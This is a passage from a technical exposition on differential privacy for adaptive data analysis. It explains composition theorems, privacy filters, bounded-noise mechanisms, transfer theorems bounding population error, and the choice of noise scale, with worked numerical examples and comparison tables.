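When ε is small, each Laplace loss is close to a fair coin flip between +ε and −ε, so the running total behaves like a random walk with steps of length ε. After k steps, the positive and negative steps have mostly cancelled, and the total is typically only about √k·ε from zero. The walk also drifts upward slightly, by at most ε²/2 per step.

In the example, the drift adds up to 0.00007 over all 10,000 queries, and the standard deviation of the total is 0.0118. Simple addition gives a worst-case total of 1.18, which is about 100 standard deviations above the total drift.

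Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and differential privacy*, turned this observation into the advanced composition theorem. For k answers that are each ε-differentially private, and any δ > 0, the whole transcript is differentially private with that δ and a total of

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term comes from a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows each step to depend on the past. It requires only that each step have mean zero given the past, which holds once the drift is subtracted. Each loss lies in an interval of length 2ε, so the centred sum exceeds ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. The second term accounts for the drift. Later proofs roughly halve this term, which makes little difference when ε is small.

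In the example with δ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is 0.0565 and the second is 0.0001. Their sum, about 0.057, is 21 times smaller than the total from simple addition. But for up to 23 queries at δ = 10⁻⁵, simple addition gives the smaller total, and it also keeps δ = 0.

Advanced composition also covers answers that each have their own δ₀, in which case the total δ becomes kδ₀ + δ. It works poorly for Gaussian noise because it allows for unlikely events twice, once in each answer and again in the sum. In the example, reserving half of the total δ for the individual answers leaves 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each. The classical rule then gives ε ≈ 0.00077 per answer, and the total ε comes to 0.39. Bun and Steinke note that this approach loosens the bound by a factor of order √ln(1/δ).

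### Adding up ρ

Concentrated differential privacy, which bounds E[exp(tZ)] for every t ≥ 0, avoids the detour because it converts to ε and δ only once, at the end. For two rounds with parameters ρ₁ and ρ₂, condition on the first answer:

E[exp(t(Z₁ + Z₂))] = E[ exp(tZ₁) · E[exp(tZ₂) | a₁] ].

The inner average is at most exp(t(t + 1)ρ₂), whichever query the analyst chose after seeing a₁. This bound is a constant, so we can move it outside the outer average. The remaining average is at most exp(t(t + 1)ρ₁). The product of the two bounds is exp(t(t + 1)(ρ₁ + ρ₂)), so the two rounds together satisfy the definition with parameter ρ₁ + ρ₂. Repeating this step extends the result to any number of rounds.

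In the example, each answer has ρ = 1/(2n²σ²) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁹, so the total is ρ ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. Laplace noise with b = σ gives the same values. The conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) then gives 0.057, the same as advanced composition. The two results agree because substituting ρ = kε²/2 into 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives ε√(2k ln(1/δ)), the square-root term in advanced composition.

Bun and Steinke also prove a sharper conversion,

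ε = ρ + 2√( ρ ln(√(πρ)/δ) ),

which improves on the first when ρ is below 1/π. It reduces the total in the example to 0.045.

The simple conversion, like the classical rule for Gaussian noise, counts the full probability of every loss above ε toward δ. According to Steinke, the exact requirement is that the average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε−Z)), where Z is the loss, be at most δ. If Z is slightly above ε, only a fraction of about Z − ε of its probability counts toward δ. In the example, the losses vary on a scale of about 0.01, so a transcript whose loss exceeds ε typically counts for about one per cent of its probability or less.

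With Gaussian noise, the worst case is that the answers to every query on S and S′ differ by the full 1/n. The total loss is then normal with mean kμ²/2 and variance kμ², where μ = 1/(nσ). This is the same distribution as for one answer with μ√k in place of μ, so the exact condition for a single Gaussian answer applies to the whole transcript. It gives the true value, ε ≈ 0.033, which is lower than 0.045.

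*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) gives the best possible guarantee that holds for every private mechanism. The worst case is randomised response, which reports a secret bit correctly with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. For any fixed pair of neighbouring samples, post-processing the output of randomised response can reproduce every ε-differentially private mechanism. The exact total therefore depends only on the number of correct reports out of k, which is a binomial count. For the example this again gives about 0.033, so the figure also applies to Laplace noise. When ε differs from round to round, computing the exact total is #P-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Adding up values of ρ takes one line of arithmetic whether or not ε varies.

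The table collects the totals for the example. Every row except the first has δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Accounting | Noise | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition (δ = 0) | Laplace | 1.18 |
| Advanced composition | Gaussian | 0.39 |
| Advanced composition | Laplace | 0.057 |
| Sum of ρ, simple conversion | either | 0.057 |
| Sum of ρ, sharper conversion | either | 0.045 |
| Exact calculation | either | 0.033 |

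For a fixed total ε, the noise in each answer must grow in proportion to the number of queries k under simple addition, but only in proportion to √k under the other methods. Reaching a total ε of 0.045 by simple addition would require Laplace noise of scale 0.22 instead of 0.0085, which would make the answers useless for averages between 0 and 1.

### Stopping times and noise levels that depend on the answers

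The original composition theorems let the analyst choose each query adaptively, but the analyst must fix the number of queries and the noise level of each answer in advance. Analysts rarely know either, because they stop when they find something interesting or ask for more precision once a pattern appears.

Suppose an analyst keeps asking queries until an answer exceeds some threshold, and happens to stop after 400. Rogers, Roth and colleagues proved that putting k = 400 into the advanced composition formula afterwards is not valid in general. The formula bounds the random walk only at a step chosen beforehand. Even if the walk is below the bound with high probability at any given step, it has many chances to cross it, and an adversarial analyst can stop when it does. Simple addition remains valid because its bound holds for every possible path of the walk.

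The usual remedy is to fix a total privacy budget instead of k. Before each new answer, a rule called a privacy filter checks whether that answer would take the total privacy loss over the budget, and ends the interaction if it would. The analyst may choose each query, its noise level and when to stop based on all earlier answers.

The first filters, from Rogers, Roth and colleagues, matched advanced composition only up to constant factors. By their formula, the 10,000 Laplace answers in the example need a budget of about 0.088 instead of 0.057. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) introduced a filter that matches the rate of advanced composition, including its constants. For concentrated differential privacy, the filter simply stops the queries before the sum of the ρ values exceeds the budget.

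The proof extends the two-round argument above. Consider the quantity

exp( t(Z₁ + … + Z_m) − t(t + 1)(ρ₁ + … + ρ_m) )

as the number of rounds m grows. The earlier answers determine ρ_m, so the definition of concentrated differential privacy ensures that this quantity does not increase on average from one round to the next. It starts at 1, so its average is still at most 1 when the interaction ends, even if the stopping time depends on the answers. Since the sum of the ρ values never exceeds the budget ρ, the average of exp(tZ) over complete transcripts is at most exp(t(t + 1)ρ). The whole interaction therefore satisfies the definition with parameter ρ, and the conversion to ε is the same as before.

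For Gaussian noise, the privacy cost of an answer is proportional to 1/σ². Half of the example's budget covers 5,000 answers at σ = 0.0085, 20,000 answers with twice that noise, or 50 answers with a tenth of it. An analyst could use the first half on a broad search and then decide how to use the rest based on the results. If the analyst needs only one more query, it can use the entire remaining budget.

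Some analysts would rather track a running bound on the privacy loss than set a budget. Rogers, Roth and colleagues call this bound a privacy odometer. They proved that it must be slightly weaker than a filter's, in effect replacing ln(1/δ) with a term of order ln(ln(n)/δ). With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this change alone would raise the bound by about 11%, and the increase shrinks as δ gets smaller.

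The privacy budget covers every answer computed from the sample, regardless of who asked. If two research groups query the same data through separate mechanisms, their privacy losses add up, and each group may choose its queries based on results the other published. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (2023) extends Whitehouse and colleagues' filter to several interactive mechanisms that run at the same time.

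### Removing the logarithm from the worst error

Sample accuracy depends on the largest of the k noise values. In the example, the Gaussian bound implies that all 10,000 values are within 0.043 of zero, or about five times σ, with probability 95%. For Laplace noise, the corresponding limit is 0.104.

In general, fixing the total at (ε, δ) makes σ proportional to

R = √(k ln(1/δ)) / (nε),

and the largest of k Gaussian noise values is of order R·√(log k). With Laplace noise and advanced composition, it is of order R·log k. Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman, in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015), proved that over a wide range of δ no private mechanism can guarantee a worst error on the sample below order R. This left open whether the factor √(log k) was necessary.

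Steinke and Ullman nearly eliminated the √(log k) factor in the worst error among k answers by correcting the answers with the largest errors. Their mechanism adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation of order R, then finds and replaces answers with unusually large errors using the sparse vector technique, a private test whose privacy loss depends mainly on how many answers fail it. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2020), in *On Avoiding the Union Bound When Answering Multiple Differentially Private Queries*, explain that the correction stays within an error of order R only if at most about k/(log k)² answers need it. Gaussian noise exceeds t standard deviations with probability of roughly exp(−t²/2), so t must be about 2√(log log k) to leave only a fraction 1/(log k)² of the answers for correction. The worst error is therefore of order R·√(log log k). Arun Ganesh and Jiazheng Zhao later reduced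 the factor to √(log log log k) by replacing the normal distribution with a related one.

Two papers removed the factor entirely in December 2020. Ghazi and colleagues apply the correction in stages, with smaller batches of answers as fewer bad ones remain. If a fraction γ of the answers is badly wrong, a search through the queries in random order should find one after about 1/γ queries, so the noise in the test has to stay small over only about 1/γ comparisons instead of all k. The method works for every δ up to one half, but it can't be used for adaptive analysis because the random ordering requires all the queries in advance.

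Dagan and Kur (2020), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, give a mechanism that works for adaptive queries. Like the Gaussian mechanism, it adds independent noise to each answer, but its noise always lies between −R and R, up to a constant factor. The worst error over k queries is therefore always of order R.

The shape of the noise distribution matters. Uniform noise between −R and R would fail because an answer within 1/n of the edge may be possible on S but impossible on S′. Such an answer has probability 1/(2nR) in each round. Keeping the total over 10,000 rounds below 10⁻⁵ would require R = 500 in the example, even though the query values lie between 0 and 1.

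Dagan and Kur instead use densities that fall smoothly to zero at the edges, such as one proportional to exp(−1/(1 − x²)²) for x between −1 and 1, stretched to the required width, so answers near the edge are extremely rare. The density must not fall too steeply, or a small shift would change it by a large factor.

The proof for adaptive queries again conditions on the transcript. The loss in round j is approximately the shift caused by the query times the slope of the log-density at the noise value. The shift depends only on earlier answers, and the noise is drawn independently of them from a symmetric distribution, so the product has mean zero given those answers. The sum over all rounds is therefore another random walk whose steps mostly cancel.

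| Mechanism | Worst error on the sample, relative to R | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | log k | yes |
| Gaussian noise | √(log k) | yes |
| Gaussian noise with one correction (Steinke and Ullman) | √(log log k) | yes |
| Repeated correction (Ghazi and colleagues) | constant | no |
| Bounded noise (Dagan and Kur) | constant | yes |

The guarantee of order R for bounded noise does not extend to values of δ that are nearly exponentially small in k. Dagan and Kur proved that independent bounded noise cannot be optimal for all of these values. Most applications use a δ far from that range.

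In practice, bounded noise is moderately better than Gaussian noise. Dagan and Kur compared their bounded-noise mechanism with optimally calibrated Gaussian noise at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The error bounds that hold with 95% probability were equal at 1,000 queries, but at a million queries the bound for bounded noise was 29% lower. They left out the correction-based mechanisms, whose error bounds have much worse constants. On samples of 800,000 or more, bounded noise could answer at least twice as many adaptive queries as Gaussian noise while keeping answers within 0.1 of the population values at 95% confidence.

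## Why a private and sample-accurate answer is also accurate for the population

With suitable noise, a mechanism designer can prove two things without knowing the population: the transcript is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and every answer is close to the query's average on the sample. A transfer theorem then implies that the answers are also accurate for the population. Researchers have proved several such theorems, and all of them build on a short argument about average error.

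### Swapping one point for a fresh one

Suppose an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure reads the sample S and outputs a statistical query q. Let xᵢ be the i-th point of S, let x′ be a fresh draw from the population, and let S′ be S with xᵢ replaced by x′. The proof by Bassily and colleagues has three steps.

1. The expected value of q(S) is the average, over all positions i, of the expected value of q(xᵢ).
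2. Let the procedure choose q from S′ instead of S, but still evaluate q at xᵢ. For any threshold z, "q(xᵢ) exceeds z" is a statement about the procedure's output, so privacy applies to it. Its probability when the procedure reads S is at most e^ε times its probability when the procedure reads S′, plus δ. Integrating over z from 0 to 1 gives the same inequality for the expected value of q(xᵢ).
3. The point xᵢ is not in S′, so a query chosen from S′ is independent of it. The expected value of q(xᵢ) is then simply the expected value of q(P).

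Together these steps give

E[q(S)] ≤ e^ε · E[q(P)] + δ.

Since q(P) is at most 1, the expected sample average exceeds the expected population average by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Applying the argument to 1 − q gives the same limit in the other direction.

The inequality gives a tighter bound for rare properties. If ε = 0.1 and the chosen query has an expected population average of 0.02, its sample average exceeds its population average by at most about 0.002 in expectation, compared with the general limit of 0.105.

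This single-query bound extends to the worst of k adaptive queries. Nikolov and Lucas (2018), in *Adaptive Data Analysis via DP*, imagine an observer who knows the population P, reads the finished transcript and picks the query with the largest population error. The observer uses only the transcript and P, so the choice is post-processing and remains (ε, δ)-differentially private. The bias bound therefore applies to the chosen query, and if the largest error on the sample has expected value at most α, the largest error on the population has expected value at most α + e^ε − 1 + δ. The number of queries affects this bound only through the noise needed to keep α and ε small.

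### Why an average is not enough

A 95% confidence interval has to hold in 95% of runs. The standard way to turn a bound on the expected error into one that holds with high probability is Markov's inequality, which divides the expected error by β, the allowed probability of failure. If the expected largest error is 0.05, this guarantees only that the error stays below 1 in 95% of runs, which is useless. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95% probability, the expected error would have to be at most 0.005, and with 99.9% probability, at most 0.0001.

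Dwork and colleagues point out that the required sample size then grows like a power of 1/β, whereas it grows only like log(1/β) for queries fixed in advance. The difference is large when many separate answers each need a small failure probability.

### The moment argument

Dwork and colleagues obtained the first bound that depends logarithmically on 1/β by applying the swap to high powers of the sample average. A high power gives extra weight to unusually large values, so bounding the expectation of that power limits how often such values occur.

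Consider pure privacy first. The power q(S)ʳ equals the average, over all lists of r positions in the sample, of the product of q at those positions. Replacing all the listed points with fresh draws changes at most r data points, so it changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(rε). For any particular query ψ that the procedure might output, this leads to

E[q(S)ʳ | q = ψ] ≤ e^(rε) · E[ψ(T)ʳ],

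where T is a fresh sample of n points. The query ψ is independent of T, so standard methods bound the right-hand side. With r ≈ 4 ln(4/β)/τ, the result is that |q(S) − q(P)| is at most τ with probability at least 1 − β, provided that ε ≤ τ/2 and n ≥ 12 ln(4/β)/τ².

A positive δ causes trouble because the condition q = ψ may have a tiny probability, and conditioning divides δ by it. Dwork and colleagues condition instead on q(P) lying in an interval of width τ, and they set aside intervals that q(P) rarely reaches. Even so, the proof divides δ by the r-th power of a number that may be well below 1. The theorem therefore requires

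δ = exp(−4 ln(8/β)/τ),

together with ε ≤ τ/4 and a sample four times as large as before. For τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this δ is about 10⁻⁸⁸.

Noise can achieve such a small δ because its scale grows only like √ln(1/δ). But ln(1/δ) is now proportional to 1/τ, so the noise must grow by an extra factor of √(1/τ). This is why the sample size in the theorem is of order √k/α^2.5, up to logarithmic factors, instead of √k/α².

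### The monitor argument

Bassily and colleagues removed the extra factor with a proof by contradiction. They suppose that a mechanism fails too often, then imagine running it many times, so that a rare failure becomes likely. This would contradict the bound on average bias.

1. Suppose that, with probability greater than β, the mechanism gives at least one answer with a population error above α.
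2. Draw T = 1/β independent samples of n points each, rounding T down, and let the analyst and the mechanism interact separately on each one. At least one interaction goes wrong with probability greater than 1 − (1 − β)ᵀ, which is at least one half.
3. An imaginary algorithm called the monitor knows the population and reads all T transcripts. It outputs the query with the largest population error and the number t of the sample behind it.
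4. The mechanism is sample-accurate, so its answer to this query is close to the query's average on sample t. The answer is often far from the population average, so the two averages must differ. The proof shows that their expected difference is at least α/4.
5. One data point can affect only one transcript, so the monitor is (ε, δ)-differentially private with respect to the combined data. A version of the bias bound for T samples limits the expected difference to e^ε − 1 + Tδ. When ε and δ are small enough, this is less than α/4, which is a contradiction.

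The factor T multiplies δ but not ε. The swap argument handles the T samples separately and weights each by the probability that the monitor selects it. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the factor e^ε appears only once, while the δ terms from the T samples add up to Tδ. Reducing δ by a factor of T offsets this and adds little noise.

For statistical queries, the theorem requires ε = α/64 and δ = αβ/32. All answers must also be within α/8 of their sample averages, except with probability αβ/16. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, δ is about 0.00016 instead of 10⁻⁸⁸. The required sample size is of order √k/α², up to logarithmic factors. Even one fixed query takes on the order of 1/α² points, so the dependence on α is the same.

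Nissim and Stemmer (2015), in *On the Generalization Properties of Differential Privacy*, used a similar repetition to bound the difference between q(S) and q(P) for any private procedure that outputs a yes-or-no query, whether or not it also reports an answer. For n ≥ (2/ε²)·ln(8/δ), the difference exceeds 13ε with probability at most (2δ/ε)·ln(2/ε). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, that probability is about 10⁻⁷. The moment argument has a smaller error limit, 4ε, but its bound on the failure probability is above 1 for these values, so it guarantees nothing. Bassily and colleagues, including Nissim and Stemmer, incorporated this work and brought the failure probability below δ/ε for a difference of 18ε.

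### The sense in which the monitor bound is optimal

The probability that an (ε, δ)-private procedure overfits by more than a multiple of ε can be well above δ. Bassily and colleagues give a simple example. Their procedure splits the sample into 1/ε blocks of εn points. For each block independently, it publishes all the block's points with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. It then outputs the query that equals 1 on every published point and 0 everywhere else.

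Each data point belongs to one block and can influence the output only if the procedure publishes that block, so the procedure is private with the given δ, even with ε = 0. If it publishes at least one block, the query's sample average is at least ε. The query's population average is zero when the population is continuous, because the query equals 1 at only finitely many points. There are 1/ε blocks, so the probability of publishing at least one is at least δ/(2ε). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the counterexample overfits with a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the theorem's upper bound is 10⁻⁸.

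The step from privacy to generalisation is therefore optimal up to constants, but this does not prove that every method needs √k/α² points. Bassily and colleagues note in the 2021 journal version that no differentially private algorithm can improve on their sample sizes for the families of queries they study, so a substantial improvement would need a weaker form of stability or a different approach.

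However, the monitor argument gives bounds with large constants, which matter in practice. Rogers and colleagues reworked the proof to make the constants as small as they could. Their version still multiplies the whole error bound by 1/(1 − (1 − β)ᵀ), because the monitor finds a bad query in only some of its runs. This factor is 1.56 for β = 0.05 and approaches 1.58 as β shrinks.

### The resampling argument

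Jung and colleagues found a proof that needs neither repetition nor high moments. It compares each answer with the query's average value over all samples that could have produced the transcript. Sample accuracy keeps the answer close to this value, and privacy keeps this value close to the population average.

After the interaction ends with transcript π, the proof replaces the sample S with a new sample S*, drawn from the conditional distribution of samples given π. This distribution is a Bayesian posterior that starts from the probability of each sample under P and updates on the transcript. Nobody could carry out this resampling in practice, since P is unknown, but the proof requires only that the distribution exists.

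The resampling lemma states that the pair (S*, π) has the same joint distribution as the original pair (S, π). The probability of obtaining transcript π and then drawing the sample s is

Pr[transcript = π] · Pr[S = s | transcript = π],

which is the probability that the original sample was s and the transcript was π. Any event involving the sample and the transcript therefore has the same probability before and after resampling. In particular, the answers are as accurate for S* as they were for S, even though the mechanism gave them before anyone drew S*.

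**Sample accuracy keeps answers close to their posterior means.** The posterior mean of the j-th query, m_j(π), is the expected value of q_j(S*) given π. If all answers are within α of their sample averages with probability at least 1 − β, then for any c > 0, all answers are within α + c of their posterior means with probability at least 1 − β/c.

To prove this, take a transcript in which some answer a_j differs from m_j(π) by more than α + c. The expected distance between a_j and q_j(S*) is at least the distance between a_j and m_j(π), so it also exceeds α + c. The part of the distance above α must then average more than c. If the mechanism clips its answers to the range from 0 to 1, which never increases their error, this excess is at most 1, so it can average more than c only if it is positive with probability greater than c. For this transcript, a_j therefore differs from q_j(S*), the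 answer on the resampled data, by more than α with probability greater than c.

By the resampling lemma, the probability of an inaccurate answer on the resampled data, averaged over all transcripts, is at most β. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an inaccurate answer conditional on the transcript exceeds c for at most a fraction β/c of transcripts.

This step does not use privacy, and it holds even for a mechanism that overfits badly. In the coin-flip example with exact answers, the final classifier has an accuracy of 79% on every sample compatible with the transcript. The posterior mean is therefore also 79%, which equals the answer. The entire 29-point error is the difference between the posterior mean and the population average.

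**Privacy keeps the posterior mean close to the population average.** Consider pure privacy first, and pick a random point X of the sample. By Bayes' rule, for each possible data point x,

Pr[X = x | π] = Pr[X = x] · Pr[π | X = x] / Pr[π].

Learning that one sample point equals x changes the probability of the transcript by a factor of at most e^ε, because it amounts to replacing one random point with x. Given the transcript, each value x is therefore at most e^ε times as likely as it is in the population. Averaging q_j over these probabilities gives

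e^(−ε) · q_j(P) ≤ m_j(π) ≤ e^ε · q_j(P),

so the posterior mean differs from the population average by at most e^ε − 1. This holds for every query and every transcript.

If δ is positive, the ratio can be large for some transcripts, so the proof considers all bad transcripts together. Choose d > 0, and let B be the set of transcripts in which some posterior mean exceeds its population average by more than e^ε − 1 + 2d. For each transcript in B, take the query with the largest excess. Privacy limits the total excess over B, with each transcript weighted by its probability, to

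(e^ε − 1) · Pr[B] + δ.

By the definition of B, the same total is greater than (e^ε − 1 + 2d) · Pr[B] whenever B has positive probability. Comparing the two bounds shows that Pr[B] is at most δ/(2d). The same argument applied to 1 − q shows that the probability of posterior means that are too low is also at most δ/(2d). All posterior means are therefore within e^ε − 1 + 2d of their population averages, except with probability at most δ/d.

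**The transfer theorem.** Adding the two distances and the two failure probabilities gives the main result. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and its answers are all within α of their sample averages with probability at least 1 − β, then for every c, d > 0 each answer is within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of its population average, except with probability at most β/c + δ/d. The theorem holds for every analyst and every population.

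In the example of 10,000 Gaussian answers about 1,000,000 data points, with σ = 0.0085, the exact calculation gave ε = 0.033 for δ = 10⁻⁵. With c = 0.001, d = 0.0005, and a failure probability of β = 0.00003 for sample accuracy, the total failure probability is β/c + δ/d = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05.

| Term | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|
| Largest noise value, α | 0.054 |
| Privacy term, e^ε − 1 | 0.034 |
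| c + 2d | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.090 |

With 95% probability, all 10,000 answers are within 9 percentage points of the true population values. Data splitting would leave only 100 data points for each query and guarantee accuracy only to within 25 percentage points.

Dividing by c and d forces β to be 1,000 times smaller than 0.03. This raises the noise term only from 0.044 to 0.054, because the bound on Gaussian noise depends on √ln(1/β). Jung and colleagues identify these two divisions as the remaining place to look for improvement in their theorem.

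The proof may also explain why ordinary analysts overfit less than in the worst case. The privacy term covers the most misleading query that anyone could build from the transcript. Jung and colleagues suggest that some analysts choose queries whose posterior means happen to lie much closer to the population averages than in the worst case. Later work uses the same posterior distribution to account for a query's variance.

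### A cleaner bound for pure privacy

When δ = 0, the division by c is unnecessary. Jung and colleagues prove that each answer is then within

α + (e^ε − 1) + √(2 ln(2/η)/n)

of its population average, except with probability β + η, for any η > 0. With n = 1,000,000 and η = 0.025, the last term is only 0.003.

The proof shows that the whole posterior distribution of q(S*), not only its mean, stays close to q(P). With the transcript fixed, we reveal the points of S* one at a time. Pure privacy keeps the expected value of q at the next point, given the transcript and the points so far, between e^(−ε)·q(P) and e^ε·q(P). The deviations from these expected values form a random walk with steps of at most 1/n, so Azuma's inequality limits their sum to √(2 ln(2/η)/n) with probability at least 1 − η. By the resampling lemma, this result also holds for the real sample. For each transcript, we only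 need to consider the query with the largest population error, so the proof needs no union bound over the k queries.

The weakness of this version is the noise it requires. Under pure privacy, the values of ε add up over queries, and Dwork and colleagues found that Laplace noise then needs a sample of order k/α², the same order as data splitting. The cleaner theorem is therefore most useful when there are few queries. Jung and colleagues could extend its proof to positive δ only by dividing δ by a factor of n, which gave a weaker result than their main theorem.

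### Queries that are not averages

Many useful statistics are not averages over single data points. Bassily and colleagues mention how far a dataset is from being well clustered and the error of the best decision tree of a given size. Their monitor argument gave the first guarantees for adaptive queries of this kind, and the resampling argument also applies to them.

Suppose that the query has sensitivity Δ and that its values lie in an interval of length 1. Jung and colleagues show that the error is at most

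α + c + (e^ε − 1 + 4d)·nΔ,

except with probability β/c + δ/d. The proof moves from the posterior distribution to a fresh sample one point at a time. Each of the n steps contributes at most about (e^ε − 1)Δ, which explains the factor nΔ. For a sensitivity of 1/n, this factor is 1 and the privacy term is the same as for statistical queries. For n = 10,000 and Δ = 0.001, the factor is 10, so ε = 0.01 contributes 0.1 to the error instead of 0.01.

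The population value also means something different for a general query. It is the expected value of the statistic on a fresh sample of n points. If the statistic is the error of the best decision tree on the sample, the population value is the expected error of a tree fitted to n new points and scored on those same points. That value is usually lower than the error of any single tree on the population, so an accurate answer can still make the tree look better than it is.

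**Minimisation queries** ask for a parameter instead of a number. The analyst specifies a loss function L(S, θ), and the mechanism returns a θ whose loss on the sample is nearly as small as possible. Fitting a regression is an example. A simple trick reduces this case to the previous one. Once the mechanism has returned θ, define a new query as the excess loss

q(S) = L(S, θ) − min over θ′ of L(S, θ′),

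and treat the mechanism as having answered 0. The returned θ is nearly optimal on the sample exactly when 0 is an accurate answer. If the loss has sensitivity Δ, the excess loss has sensitivity at most 2Δ, because each of its two parts can change by Δ. The privacy term therefore doubles to 2(e^ε − 1 + 4d)·nΔ. The resulting bound also limits how much worse θ is on fresh data than the best single parameter.

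When the choices form a list, adding noise to a parameter can be meaningless, so the mechanism may have to use a different kind of randomness. The exponential mechanism selects each candidate with a probability that falls exponentially as its loss increases. For k adaptive minimisation queries over D candidates, with losses of sensitivity 1/n, Bassily and colleagues give a required sample size of order log(D)·√k/α², up to further logarithmic factors. For a class of convex losses with p parameters, the required size is about √(pk)/α².

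**Other statistical conclusions** are covered by a theorem that Dwork and colleagues prove for pure privacy, which applies to any kind of output, not just those involving a query or a loss. Suppose each possible output y has a set of samples on which it would be misleading, such as those on which a particular significance test gives a false positive. Suppose also that, for any y fixed in advance, the sample falls in that set with probability at most β. If a private procedure chooses y from a sample of n data points and ε ≤ √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), the probability of a misleading conclusion is at most 3√β. For example, if each test has a false-positive rate of at most one in a million when fixed in advance, and a procedure with ε ≤ 0.083 uses 1,000 data points to select one, the probability of a false positive is at most 0.3%.

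### The mutual-information route

Daniel Russo and James Zou took a different approach, based on how much information the transcript contains about the sample. The mutual information between the sample and the transcript is the average of

ln( Pr[S = s and transcript = π] / (Pr[S = s] · Pr[transcript = π]) ).

The mutual information between two variables is zero when they are independent, and post-processing cannot increase it. Rogers and colleagues combined a corrected version of the Russo–Zou bound with concentrated differential privacy.

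1. If the whole interaction satisfies concentrated differential privacy with parameter ρ, the mutual information I is at most ρn. For k Gaussian answers, this gives I ≤ k/(2nσ²).
2. An observer who knows the population picks the query with the largest population error. By post-processing, the observer's choice has a mutual information with the sample of at most I.
3. For this query, the expected value of (q(S) − q(P))² is at most (2I − ln(1 − λ))/(4nλ), for any λ between 0 and 1. When I is large, the best choice of λ makes this only slightly more than I/(2n).
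4. Chebyshev's inequality turns the expected square into a bound that holds with high probability. Allowing half of β for this step and half for the noise, the difference between the sample and population averages is at most

√( (2I − ln(1 − λ)) / (2nβλ) ).

The noise adds its usual σ·√(2 ln(4k/β)) to the error bound. The required sample size still grows like √k/α², but it also grows like √(1/β), because mutual information is an average over runs and can be small even if the transcript reveals a great deal about the sample in a few of them. Bassily and colleagues likewise found that under notions of stability weaker than differential privacy, the failure probability falls only polynomially as the permitted error grows.

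The table applies each argument to the same 10,000 Gaussian answers. For the moment and monitor bounds, it uses the versions in which Rogers and colleagues tracked the constants. Both columns use the same noise, but the privacy analysis for 99.9% uses δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the monitor and resampling rows, which raises ε to 0.045.

| Argument | Error bound at 95% | Error bound at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | 0.25 | 0.29 |
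| Moments (Dwork and colleagues) | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Monitor (Bassily and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Resampling (Jung and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Mutual information (Rogers and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

In this example, the mutual-information bound is slightly better than the resampling bound at 95% but worse than data splitting at 99.9%. The resampling bound hardly changes between the two levels. The moment argument is worse than data splitting in both columns, even though the sample size it requires grows more slowly with k.

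### Privacy budgets that guarantee nothing

Like the bound on average overfitting, the transfer theorem guarantees nothing once ε passes ln 2, or about 0.69, because its privacy term e^ε − 1 then exceeds 1. At ε = 1, the budget Ted used for the 50 medical counts, the term is 1.72, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that conclusions about the population are valid. That budget still gives the people in the dataset meaningful privacy, because one person's record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

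The two goals differ because overfitting adds up over the whole sample. A slight shift in the distribution of each data point may reveal little about any one person, but if the shifts all favour the same query, the sample average moves by the full amount.

The exact threshold of 0.69 comes from simplifying the bound. Under pure privacy, the posterior mean of q is at most e^ε times q(P), and the posterior mean of 1 − q is at least e^(−ε) times its population average. Together, these limits imply that the posterior mean differs from q(P) by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is always below 1. At ε = 1, this still allows a difference of 46 percentage points. An analyst who wants a total error of 10 points must keep the privacy term below 0.1 and allow for error from the noise, so by the transfer theorem ε has to be well under 0.1 for the entire interaction.

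## Choosing the noise scale

The transfer theorem bounds the population error by a noise term and an overfitting term. Raising the standard deviation σ of the noise increases the noise term because it moves every answer further from its sample average, but it reduces the overfitting term because the answers reveal less about individual data points, which lowers ε. Rogers and colleagues note that a great deal of noise makes the choice of queries almost independent of the data but ruins the answers, while very little noise gives answers that fit the sample well and the population badly.

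### Balancing the two terms

The largest of k Gaussian noise values is of order σ√(log k). The overfitting term e^ε − 1 is close to ε when ε is small, and for k Gaussian answers ε is of order √k/(nσ). Leaving out constants and a factor that depends on log(1/δ), the total error is about

σ√(log k) + √k/(nσ).

The product of these two terms does not depend on σ, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

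σ ≈ k^(1/4) / (√n · (log k)^(1/4)),

and an error of about 2·(k log k)^(1/4)/√n. Up to logarithms, σ should be of order k^(1/4)/√n, and an error of α needs a sample of order √k/α². Sixteen times as many queries require twice the noise and double the error, and a sample four times as large restores the original error.

The two error terms are equal at the best σ. If σ is f times that value, one term is multiplied by f and the other is divided by f, so the total error grows by a factor of (f + 1/f)/2. Making σ 50% too large raises the error by 8%, and doubling or halving it raises the error by 25%. The formula underestimates the error when σ is far too small, because e^ε − 1 then grows faster than ε.

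The error of order k^(1/4)/√n applies to queries with no particular structure. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) obtains an error of order √(γ₂/n), up to logarithms, where γ₂ is a norm of the matrix that lists every query's value at every possible data point. For k yes-or-no queries, γ₂ is at most √k, so this error is at most of order k^(1/4)/√n, up to logarithms. For some families, such as queries that ask what fraction of values lie below each of many thresholds, γ₂ is much smaller.

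### The exact minimisation

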